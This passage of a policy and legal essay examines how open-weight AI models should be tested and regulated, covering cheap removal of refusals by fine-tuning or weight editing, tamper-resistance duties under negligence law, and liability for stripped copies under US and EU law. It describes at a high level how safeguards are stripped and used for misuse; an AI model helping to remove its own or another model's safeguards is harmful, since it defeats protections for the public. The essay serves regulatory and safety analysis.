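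The agencies also tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

The assessment reports no attempt to retrain Kimi K3 or remove its refusals, and no biology tests. Not removing the refusals matters little for the cybersecurity results, since the model's safeguards had not stopped it from trying to develop exploits. But training it on such attacks might have made it better at them. The assessment also doesn't show how much Kimi K3 would help someone working on a biological virus if its refusals were removed, or how easily the governor's aide could get it to obey. A government can therefore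 test a model days before its weights are released and still know little about the versions people will make from it.

Voluntary practice evidently isn't enough to make developers routinely evaluate open-weight models in proportion to their risks. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proposes four criteria for such evaluation and reviews 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

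### Who runs the test, and with what budget

The developer is the obvious choice to run a legally required test, because it has the weights before anyone else and knows the model best. But it also benefits from a weak attack, which makes the model look safe. To address this, a legislature could require the developer to run the full test and give the weights to an outside body that repeats part of it. The outside body needs the weights because it has to be able to retrain the model however it likes, which access to a hosted service would not allow.

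A government institute such as CAISI makes sense as the outside tester for weapons risks because it can draw on classified knowledge. It is less suited to testing protective dispositions, because the government that employs the testers may be the one the disposition is meant to restrain, and an official who hopes to stay in power unlawfully has no reason to want a thorough test. Universities or independent auditors would be safer there. Once the weights are published, anyone can also repeat the developer's attack and expose a false report, a check that closed models lack.

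The law would also have to specify how strong an attacker developers must simulate. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats this as a problem of classifying the people who might misuse a model. A hobbyist with a laptop and a state with its own data center call for very different tests, and it would be wasteful to require the most expensive one for every release.

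*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes requiring an evaluation only if it is informative enough to be useful and no evaluation with a lighter burden would be equally informative. The regulator then weighs the extra information against the extra burden. Testers would start with less demanding methods and move to more demanding ones if the results were inconclusive, suggested a higher risk or came close to the top of the scale. OpenAI's tests show why the last condition matters. On one multiple-choice test of practical biological knowledge, the best models, open and closed, already scored within five points of the estimate for human experts, so the test could measure little further progress.

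The cheap stage of testing may be enough for refusals. OpenAI needed expensive training to find out whether gpt-oss could become better at biology, but the governor's aide only needs a model that agrees to draft the letters, not one that drafts them better. A tester can find out how easily the ordinary stripping methods make a model agree.

Some of the attack data needs to stay secret. If every tester used the same public examples, results would be easy to compare, but developers could train their models to withstand exactly those examples. *TamperBench* (2026) could provide the public part, since it offers a common set of attacks, including harmful fine-tuning, harmless fine-tuning and attacks in several languages, with standard measures of harmful answers and general ability. A regulator could add private examples and change them regularly.

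### What counts as passing

A model can pass a test for dangerous capabilities because it is weak. OpenAI's attack removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals, but the model still came out below the danger level because it didn't know enough biology and was poor at long cyberattacks. That is a good reason to publish a model, but the result depended on the state of the technology in 2025. All the models OpenAI tested that summer failed in its simulated networks unless they had hints. A year later, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step network attack in a different simulation. The scores aren't directly comparable, but developers can't count on open models staying below such limits. Casper and colleagues cite research that puts open models only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

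Testers could instead measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models. This avoids blocking a model that gives criminals nothing new. But if each developer may go slightly beyond the last, small steps can add up to a dangerous model without any developer failing the test. Wallace and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well. A legal test that considered only marginal risk would also reward developers for waiting until a less careful competitor had published a more dangerous model.

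Neither measure suits the governor's case. A capability limit would exclude every model good enough for office work, and a marginal test would let every model through because capable stripped models are already available.

Developers would be unlikely to pass a test of whether the refusals themselves survive attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that recent research used fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples to reverse methods for making open-weight models resistant. Some newer defenses last longer against particular attacks, but a worst-case test would include other attacks. Requiring models to pass such a test before release would therefore probably amount to a ban on capable open-weight models.

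If a regulator scored models by how many refusals an attack removes, a model that never refused would get a perfect score. GLM-5.2 would get one on the offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, because it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The regulator should measure how often the model refuses after the attack, and separately check whether it refused enough before.

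*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that assessing the worst case for an open-weight model requires analyzing the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning, but that it is still unclear how to estimate this harm rigorously. For now, this uncertainty favors requiring developers to run the test and report the results, rather than requiring their models to reach a set refusal rate. What should happen if the test reveals dangerous capabilities is a separate decision.

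### Published removal tests

Tech Against Terrorism has proposed roughly this requirement for every developer that publishes the weights of a leading model. The developer would first try to remove the model's safety behavior and publish the results. The organization says it knows of no major open-weight release accompanied by such a test. OpenAI's study comes close. It reports that refusals fell to nearly 0%, but it doesn't report how many training steps that took or how much it cost.

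A useful report would give those figures, along with the methods, the refusal rates before and after the attack, and any loss of general ability. A state agency choosing a model for its offices could then see whether one dishonest employee could remove its refusals in an afternoon. The developer should keep the stripped weights private, as OpenAI did. Publishing the method for removing refusals would do little harm, because free tools already automate it. Data that makes a model better at biology is more sensitive, so the developer could give it to the regulator confidentially.

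The report would go out of date, because a model might withstand every known attack at release and fail against one invented two months later. Che and colleagues offer some hope that a limited set of tests can anticipate new attacks. When they compared how well eleven attacks worked on different models, three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. They also found that fine-tuning attacks usually did better than the best input attacks, so developers can use fine-tuning attacks to detect weaknesses to jailbreaks that nobody has tried yet.

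There is no comparable evidence that today's fine-tuning attacks predict future ones. A legislature could therefore require developers to repeat the test on their published models when a substantially better attack appears. Retesting would come too late for the copies already in circulation, but it would warn the offices using them and give developers better evidence for their next release.

Worst-case testing is done on an altered version of the model, so it directly answers the common objection that testing open models is pointless because criminals will use altered versions. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) replies less directly, but correctly, that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out.

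NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues, by contrast, that publishing weights improves safety because many researchers can then examine a model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards. NVIDIA sells the chips that people use to run these models, so it has an interest in their spread. The argument is still credible, because outsiders found most of the failures in existing defenses and needed the weights to do it. But they usually find a weakness after anyone who wants to exploit it already has a copy of the model, which is a reason for developers to do some of this testing before release as well.

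Cost is a more serious objection, though it applies mainly to capability tests. A small company that trains a modest model cannot spend a million dollars attacking it. The framework by Tse and colleagues covers only models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the current frontier, to avoid burdening the rest of the open ecosystem. A legislature could likewise require the expensive test only for models above a measured level of capability. Exempting companies by size would work less well, because a small company can also release a dangerous model.

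Testing whether a model's guardrails can be removed takes little enough work that more developers could be required to do it. Tech Against Terrorism thinks a competent team could test a leading open model in a few weeks, and smaller models should take less time. A public institute could run the test for developers that lack the staff.

People who publish derivatives would usually need an exemption. A hospital that wants to share a model it has adapted for writing discharge letters should not have to repeat an attack that the original developer has already carried out with far more money and skill. The exemption should not apply to a derivative that is substantially more capable than the original in a dangerous field, because the earlier test might no longer cover the worst case.

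## What standard of care could the law set for tamper resistance?

Under ordinary negligence law, a developer would have to harden an open-weight model against retraining only if the harm this prevented outweighed the burden of doing it. Current methods for protecting refusals would often fail that test because people can undo them so quickly. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is more likely to pass. A legislature could set a stricter standard, but one that no known method can meet would amount to a ban on open release.

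### Weighing a precaution against the harm

A person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that a reasonable person would have taken. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner should have kept an attendant on board in a busy harbor. He reasoned that an owner is at fault if the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Precautions rarely remove a risk completely, so for hardening the comparison becomes:

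$$B < (p_0 - p_1) \times L$$

Here $B$ is the cost of hardening, $L$ is the harm that a stripped version could cause, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities of that harm without and with hardening.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, hardening a model would cost its developer $2 million, and a version stripped of its safeguards could cause $1 billion of harm. Without hardening, the probability of that harm is 0.5%, so the expected harm is $5 million. If hardening cuts the probability to 0.4%, it reduces expected harm by $1 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer doesn't have to do it. If hardening cuts the probability to 0.1%, it reduces expected harm by $4 million, so the developer does have to do it. The break-even probability is 0.3%, where the reduction in expected harm equals the $2 million cost.

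The duty therefore depends on how durable the hardening is. Suppose people use a model for two years, and the hardening works perfectly for one month before somebody publishes a stripped version. If the harm is equally likely in every month, hardening removes one twenty-fourth of the risk and saves about $210,000. In some of the tests by Zloczower and colleagues, hardened models ended up almost as harmful as unhardened ones, which would put the saving close to zero.

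The cost of hardening a model includes losses to its users as well as the developer's spending. If hardening made a popular model as much worse as TAR made Llama, users could lose far more than $2 million. Filtering biology out of the training data looks better on both cost and benefit, because it is cheap and its protection seems to last longer, although researchers dispute how long.

Hardening this model prevents very little if the governor's aide can download another stripped model of similar quality, and each developer can make that argument for as long as the others do nothing. A legislature can deal with this by putting the same duty on all developers at once, but a court judges one developer at a time. A court would also never have figures as precise as these. A jury would hear experts disagree about the probabilities, probably after a disaster had made the risk look obvious.

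### Modifications the maker could foresee

Someone injured by a product can also claim that its design was defective. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, they usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Manufacturers often respond that somebody altered the product after it left their control, and states differ in how they treat that defense.

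In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker had injured his hand in a plastic-molding machine after his employer cut a hole in the safety gate. New York's highest court held that a manufacturer need not design a product whose safety features nobody can circumvent. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the court let a claim proceed over a forklift that the manufacturer had sold with a removable overhead guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), it added that a manufacturer may have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard, even when the design claim fails. New Jersey's courts are more favorable to injured people and can hold a manufacturer liable for objectively foreseeable alterations.

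Models stripped of their refusals are so common that an open-weight developer could hardly deny it foresaw their removal. Under New Jersey's approach, the developer would probably lose the argument about alteration. In New York, it would rely on *Robinson*, while the injured person would compare the model to the forklift, because developers publish weights partly so that people can change them. The comparison is imperfect because the forklift's guard was designed to be removable, whereas a model's refusals are not.

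Finding an alternative design is harder. Someone harmed by a virus could argue that the developer should have filtered the training data. In the governor's case, no known design reliably keeps a model's office skills while making its refusals permanent. The injured person could argue that the developer should have kept the weights private, but a court might see that as a different kind of product, which courts are often reluctant to treat as an alternative design.

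Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 discussion draft would have relaxed this requirement for some AI systems. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), claimants would not have had to prove that a reasonable alternative existed if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". This exception probably wouldn't help claimants in a case over a model that millions of people use for lawful work. The draft would also have treated deployers who substantially modify a system as developers. That affects who pays for the harm, not how much care the original developer owed.

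### Pistols and painkillers

California already regulates a product by how easily its owner can alter it. Since July 1, 2026, its 2025 law AB 1127 has barred licensed dealers from selling certain semiautomatic pistols. CalMatters summarizes the law as covering pistols that have a cross-shaped trigger bar and that a person can readily turn into a machine gun "by hand or with common household tools". Owners convert them by attaching a small device called a converter. The number of converted pistols that police recovered in crimes nationwide rose 784% between 2019 and 2023, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Can California protect its gun control laws?* (2026).

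The bill's drafters also anticipated token compliance. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1127* (2025), an analysis of the bill, explains that a pistol is exempt if its trigger bar is shielded from the converter, but not if it merely has a piece of plastic molded into the rear of the frame. A law on model weights would need a similar clause, because a developer could otherwise comply by adding a hardening step known to be useless.

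For weights, the equivalent of household tools would be a laptop and free software, and probably every current open-weight model with refusals would fail. Gunmakers, by contrast, can sell their pistols again after a redesign that prevents conversion, according to Everytown's *AB 1127 Stops the Spread of DIY Machine Guns in California*, a fact sheet from a sponsor of the bill. California makes this point in court, arguing that the law directs manufacturers to redesign their guns and is not a categorical ban. The federal Justice Department disagrees and has sued. Legal Newsline's *Judge nixes Trump DOJ’s bid for quick block on California ‘Glock Ban’* reports that in July a judge refused to suspend the law but did not decide whether it violates the Second Amendment.

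The comparison fails in other ways too. Every pistol needs its own converter, but one person can strip the safety behavior from a model and give copies to everyone. A converter also has a single purpose and is already illegal, while the software that retrains a model to stop refusing requests can also retrain it to write discharge letters. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a ban on software meant to bypass AI safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The ban might cover a dedicated abliteration tool, but it could hardly cover general training software.

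A state that set its own tamper-resistance standard could also face a legal challenge for regulating business outside its borders. In 2024, a federal court blocked part of an earlier California law on the gun industry because it affected sales made entirely in other states. Developers could raise the same objection to a state's tamper-resistance standard because they usually publish one set of weights for the whole world.

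American drug regulation offers a less demanding model. In 2010, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a version of the painkiller OxyContin that is harder to crush and dissolve, and in 2013 it refused to accept generic copies of the original version. The agency does not require every opioid to have such protection. A manufacturer that wants to claim it has to show that the tablet deters abuse, but does not have to show that it prevents abuse entirely. The FDA's 2015 guidance recommends that these manufacturers try to defeat their own tablets by progressively harder methods, test how much the drug appeals to experienced recreational users, and keep studying abuse after the product goes on sale.

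This kind of relative standard suits weights better than the household-tools test, because a developer could show how much harder it had made the safeguards to remove. But the FDA has powers over drugs that nobody has over published weights. In 2017, it asked the maker of Opana ER to withdraw a reformulated version of the painkiller because people had started injecting it instead of snorting it. Withdrawal works for pills because pharmacies stop selling them and the remaining stock runs out. Economists also found that the new OxyContin led many people to switch to heroin, much as the governor's aide could switch to another model.

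### Three ways to write the standard

A duty of reasonable care is the most flexible option. It becomes more demanding as hardening techniques improve, and it would require little of someone who publishes a weak model. However, a developer may not find out whether it complied until a court rules years later, and the injured person has to prove carelessness using evidence that the developer holds.

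California's gun-industry law partly addresses this problem. The claimant must show that a company created a reasonably foreseeable risk of the harm and could have prevented or substantially reduced that risk with reasonable controls. The company must then prove that it had such controls, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explains. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to keep good records of their hardening tests.

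A legislature could instead require the state of the art, meaning the best method available, whether or not competitors use it. Courts already refuse to treat common practice as a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for sailing without working radios, which would have received storm warnings, even though few tugs had radios. He observed that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices.

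But nobody can yet say with confidence which hardening method is best, whereas everyone knew that a radio could receive a weather report. RepNoise's results varied from run to run, and PATCHER's come only from its own developers. A government body would have to compare the methods independently and publish a list, and even the best method on it might not help much. A strict state-of-the-art rule would require the $2 million hardening in the hypothetical even if it saved only $1 million.

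The most predictable rule would require the developer to show that removing the model's refusals takes at least a fixed amount of computing or money under a prescribed set of attacks. A regulator could check this before release. The rule also fits the conclusion of Casper and colleagues that hardening can only make harmful fine-tuning onerous.

Any such minimum would go out of date quickly. Removal became cheaper so fast that a $100 minimum set in 2023 would probably have needed revision within about a year. The number also measures only what the first person to remove the safety behavior pays.

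For refusals, reasonable care backed by a prescribed removal test and the Californian burden of proof seems the best choice for now. A fixed minimum makes more sense for knowledge related to biological weapons, because the cost of tampering there includes finding data and experts as well as renting computers, and is less likely to fall sharply when somebody publishes a better tool.

### The Senate negotiators' duty of care

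In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a "duty of care" for developers of the most advanced models, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Companies would have had to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and to stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

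Four days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that, under the proposal, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps and send in government auditors. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". The accounts rely on unnamed aides and lobbyists, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) noted that nobody had published the bill's text.

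Even on a generous reading, the duty would probably not have covered the governor. Cruz described the target as catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". For those risks, a duty to design with prevention in mind could have supported an argument for filtering training data before publishing weights.

Some advocates wanted companies to have less discretion. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups called for mandatory government standards (ARI, 2026). They have a point about tamper resistance, because a company that defines reasonable hardening for itself can choose to test against an attack that its model withstands. But a government standard needs a reliable measurement, and the government would face the same technical uncertainty about refusals as the companies do.

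*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election. Democrats then won both chambers. Cruz now hopes for agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* describes several competing drafts in December, with no consensus on their core ideas or on whether federal law should override state law. President Trump, who can veto any bill, has repeatedly opposed new rules.

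### Is a standard nobody can meet a ban?

Critics can call any tamper-resistance duty a disguised ban on open release, and they are right if the duty is absolute or sets a fixed minimum that no existing model can reach. If a legislature applied the household-tools test to refusals, developers could not redesign their models to comply and would have to keep their weights private.

The objection is weaker against reasonable care, because negligence law doesn't require anyone to prevent every harm. A developer that used the worthwhile precautions has met the standard even if someone removes its model's safeguards the next day. The injured person could still argue that publishing the weights was careless. The court would then compare the total expected harm with the benefits of open release. In the hypothetical, the expected harm is $5 million, and a widely used open model is probably worth more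 than that to its users. If the possible harm were a pandemic costing $1 trillion, the expected harm at the same probability would be $5 billion, and publication would be much harder to defend.

A legislature could avoid most of this dispute by requiring developers to try the hardening methods that are worth their cost, then publish a removal test of the kind that Tech Against Terrorism has proposed. Every developer can do that today, so the duty wouldn't effectively ban open-weight releases.

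Such a duty could easily become a formality, however. A developer might run a minimal hardening step, report that it failed within minutes, and release the model anyway. The disclosure would still be useful to buyers, and a court could use it as evidence of what the developer knew. That legal risk gives developers a reason to avoid learning about weaknesses in their safeguards, so the law would have to make testing compulsory and specify how hard they must try to break them. It should also let a developer skip hardening that noticeably damages the model, as long as the developer publishes the results that justify the decision.

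### Harm without a single victim

If the governor uses a stripped model to stay in office, a court would struggle to estimate $L$. Negligence law mostly compensates identifiable people for injuries and damaged property. The governor's plan may injure nobody physically, and the loss falls on everyone in the state. Federal courts generally refuse to hear complaints about a harm that all citizens share equally.

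California's SB 53 would miss such a harm, and so would at least one proposed federal law. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill under which the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of deaths, injuries or damage on the scale SB 53 uses. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

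Courts sometimes award damages for a lost vote. In *Ashby v. White* (1703), an English voter whom officials had turned away from the polls won damages even though his candidates had been elected. In *Memphis Community School District v. Stachura* (1986), the US Supreme Court ruled that damages cannot rest on the abstract importance of a constitutional right, but it left room to compensate people who had been unable to vote. The voters in the two hostile counties might have similar claims against the officials who discarded their ballots. A claim against the developer of the model that drafted the petition would be much more remote, and adding up damages for individual votes would still leave out what the rest of the state had lost.

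A court could use the cost of a new election as a substitute, but this would be far too low. California's 2021 recall election cost about $200 million. If $L$ in the hypothetical were $200 million, the better hardening would save only $800,000, so the developer would not have to spend $2 million on it. The developer would therefore have to take the precaution to prevent a $1 billion accident but not to prevent the loss of an elected government, mainly because the accident is easier to price.

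The legislature should therefore make that judgment itself. It could require specific precautions for protective dispositions and set a fixed penalty for omitting them, so that courts would not have to put a value on an election. It would also have to decide who can sue, since the state's attorney general may be the governor's ally. California's gun-industry law allows city attorneys and county counsel, as well as the attorney general, to bring cases. Under a similar rule for AI, lawyers for the two hostile counties could sue a developer without asking the governor's allies.

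## Who is liable when a modified model causes harm?

The user who did the harm and the company that sold them access to the modified model are the easiest to hold liable. The person who removed the model's refusals is often anonymous or unable to pay. The original developer can usually pay damages, but an American court may decide that other people's acts caused the injury, rather than the release of the weights. A new European directive may make developers easier to sue, though it is uncertain whether it covers published weights.

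### The neighbor's claim

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that refuses to explain how to make poison gas. An anonymous enthusiast removes the refusals and uploads the result. Someone else compresses that version and uploads it again, and a small firm runs the compressed copy behind a paid chat app, which it advertises as having no restrictions. A customer asks the app how to make poison gas at home, follows the answer and permanently damages his neighbor's lungs. The neighbor wants $1 million for her medical bills and lost earnings.

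Her case against the customer is simple, because she only has to prove that he deliberately exposed her to the gas and show what the injury cost her. But he probably doesn't have $1 million, and liability insurance generally excludes deliberate harm.

The neighbor's best remaining option is to sue the app firm. Under American negligence law, she has to show that the firm owed her a duty of care, that it was careless and that its carelessness caused her injury. The firm chose a model without refusals and could have filtered the requests. It may also have records of what the customer asked and what the model answered. She could add a product liability claim, since a federal judge in Florida let such claims over a chatbot app go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). But that case concerned harm to the app's own user. If the customer had run the model on his laptop, she would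 have no app firm to sue.

The redistributor only compressed the file. The neighbor would have to show that a reasonable person would not have passed it on, and the redistributor could reply that the stripped version was already public. This reply is weaker if the app firm could not have afforded to run the uncompressed version.

The modifier is more clearly at fault, because he removed the behavior that would have stopped the answer. The neighbor still has to find him and show that he should have foreseen this kind of injury. Proving that he aided the attack would be harder, because the neighbor would have to show that he helped knowingly. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting the group behind it use their ordinary services. A modifier who offers the same file to everyone has a similar defense,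 although Twitter had not removed a safeguard.

To hold the developer liable, the neighbor has to show that it took too little care, which is difficult while hardening methods work so poorly. She also has to show that this carelessness caused her injury.

### Does someone else's crime excuse the developer?

In the United States, a plaintiff generally has to prove that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The developer can respond that the user would have found the same instructions in a book or used another model with its safeguards removed. If that is more likely than not, the claim will usually fail, however careless the developer was. This argument is strong when the model gave instructions for making a well-known poison, but weaker when it wrote malicious software to the user's specifications.

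The neighbor may also struggle to prove which model gave the answer. Tse and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models cannot trace a particular misuse to its source. In this case the app firm's records would identify the model, but a private copy might leave no records outside the user's own computer.

After the release, one stranger stripped the model of its safety behavior and another attacked the neighbor. Even if the release contributed to the injury, the developer is not liable if a court decides that either act was a superseding cause, meaning one that broke the connection between the release and the injury.

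Older decisions often excused a careless company if someone else's deliberate crime led to the harm. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), a railroad had spilled gasoline in a street and a man's match set it alight. Kentucky's highest court held that the railroad could be liable if he had dropped the match carelessly, but not if he had meant to start a fire. Modern courts usually ask whether the crime was foreseeable. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a crime does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that crime made the defendant's conduct careless.

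Two terrorism cases show how much discretion this leaves courts. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court threw out a suit against fertilizer makers over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. The building's owner argued that the makers could have made their product harder to turn into a bomb, but the court held that they had no duty to do so and that the bombers' acts were a superseding cause. In *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003), by contrast, a federal judge refused to dismiss claims that Boeing had made its cockpit doors too easy to break through. He reasoned that Boeing could have foreseen that hijackers might get into the cockpit.

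A model's refusals are more like the door than the fertilizer, because developers add them to stop people with harmful aims. But the hijackers broke through the door themselves, whereas the customer used a model that a stranger had already altered. A court could therefore rule for either side. The neighbor would probably have a better chance if a statute required developers to guard against the removal of refusals, because the modifier would then have done what the duty was meant to prevent.

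Congress could also change the rules for these lawsuits directly. A House Democrat has proposed draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Such a law would help the neighbor only if it addressed models that someone else has altered. If it only made carelessness easier to prove, the developer could still argue that two strangers caused the injury.

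### California's $10 million line

California's legislature tried to settle in advance who is responsible for a modified model. It passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model would have counted as the developer of a new model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

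Below that threshold, the original developer stayed responsible. It had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing or materially enabling "critical harm", and it could not release a model if its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. Its safety plan had to describe how its tests assessed the risks of later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards.

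This division makes sense for models stripped of their refusals. Removing refusals for $2.50 mostly exposes abilities that the original developer put in the model, whereas fine-tuning that costs more than $10 million may add new abilities, and whoever pays for it can afford to test them.

The final wording had an odd gap, however. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning stayed below the computing limit and also cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy stripped of its safeguards by $2.50 of fine-tuning was not a derivative. A copy stripped by editing the weights was, because the bill defined fine-tuning as exposing a model to additional data. This was probably a drafting mistake. Foley & Lardner (2024), summarizing the July 2024 version, mentions only the computing limit for fine-tuned copies. A court could have corrected the mistake, since the bill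 called for a liberal reading.

The neighbor would have gained little from the bill even without the gap. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from certain causes, at least $500 million in damage from others, or comparably grave harm. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. The enforcement provisions, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), let the attorney general sue but gave injured people no claim of their own. A violation that caused injury or threatened public safety carried a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. If that compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones.

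The bill also voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to people in exchange for using its products, so a developer could not have used its license to make modifiers liable for everything. Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be as dangerous. His objection has held up, since the models whose safeguards people remove on a laptop would have fallen far below the bill's threshold.

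### The EU's one-third rule

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act does not specify who must comply when someone modifies a general-purpose model. The European Commission tried to fill this gap in July 2025 with its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the original training compute.

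A worked example shows how far removal falls below this line, again counting six operations per parameter for each token. If the enthusiast fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, which is generous for removing refusals, he uses:

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{7} = 4.2 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations}$$

If the developer trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, one third of its computing is:

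$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 2.8 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations}$$

The threshold is about 67,000 times what the enthusiast used. He would have to fine-tune the model on about 667 billion tokens to reach it.

A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead, which Freshfields gives as one third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for others. Even the lower threshold is about 7,900 times what the enthusiast used. Editing the weights takes no training, so it would use even less. In practice, removing safety behavior never reaches the threshold. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications need almost no computing. Unlike most critics of open weights, he responds by arguing for controls built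 into hardware instead of limits on access to models.

The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold because most people who fine-tune a model should not have to take on a provider's duties, according to its *General FAQ*. The hospital with its discharge letters is a good example of why. Modifiers who cross the threshold usually have to document only their own changes and new training data. For models with systemic risk, they must meet all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

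The guidelines could be read to cover the removal of safety behavior, because removing it from a very capable model arguably causes a significant change in the model's systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only indicative. But the FAQ describes the figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider, which suggests that the Commission would not read the test so broadly. Neither document binds the EU's Court of Justice. Under a better rule, anyone who deliberately removes safety behavior from a model and publishes the result would also become a provider, however little computing the removal took, and the hospital would still be exempt.

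Below the threshold, the guidelines do not assign a copy stripped of its safety behavior to the original developer as clearly as SB 1047 did. The European Commission (2025) treats later work by or for the original provider as part of the same model, but states that "different considerations apply" when another actor modifies it. The provider of a model with systemic risk must still assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life, which could include the risk that others will strip it. There may be no one with a provider's duties for the stripped copy itself, and fines under the AI Act would not compensate the person harmed.

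### Product liability in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is more useful to the neighbor. It covers products, including software, that reach the market from December 9, 2026. She would have to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

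The app firm would probably count as the manufacturer of its app. It would also be liable for a defective model inside the app, even if it got the model for free from a hobbyist. Once the neighbor had shown that her claim was plausible, the firm would have to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still made the defect or the causal link excessively hard to prove, she would only have to show that it was likely for the court to presume it.

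Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then markets it also counts as a manufacturer. This could apply to a company that sells a model stripped of its safety behavior. It probably wouldn't apply to the enthusiast, because the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Where product safety rules set no threshold for a substantial modification, a change counts only if it increases the risk and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee it. A developer that tests how easily people can remove its model's refusals has foreseen their removal, so its careful testing could excuse a commercial modifier who removes them. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) could prevent this, because it treats any change to a product's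 risk profile as substantial and does not mention foresight. The one-third rule shouldn't decide whether a modification is substantial here, since the European Commission limits the guidelines containing it to the AI Act.

The developer normally escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably arose after release. But this defense fails if the defect came from a substantial modification within the developer's control. The European Union directive defines control to include modifications that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to", and most open licenses permit everyone to modify the model. The neighbor could argue that such a license is consent and that the developer therefore remains liable for the stripped version.

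The developer would answer that a general permission to modify a model is not consent to removing its refusals. This seems the more natural reading, but the directive doesn't settle the question. A license that prohibited removal would strengthen the developer's answer, but the developer might then lose its partial exemption from the AI Act.

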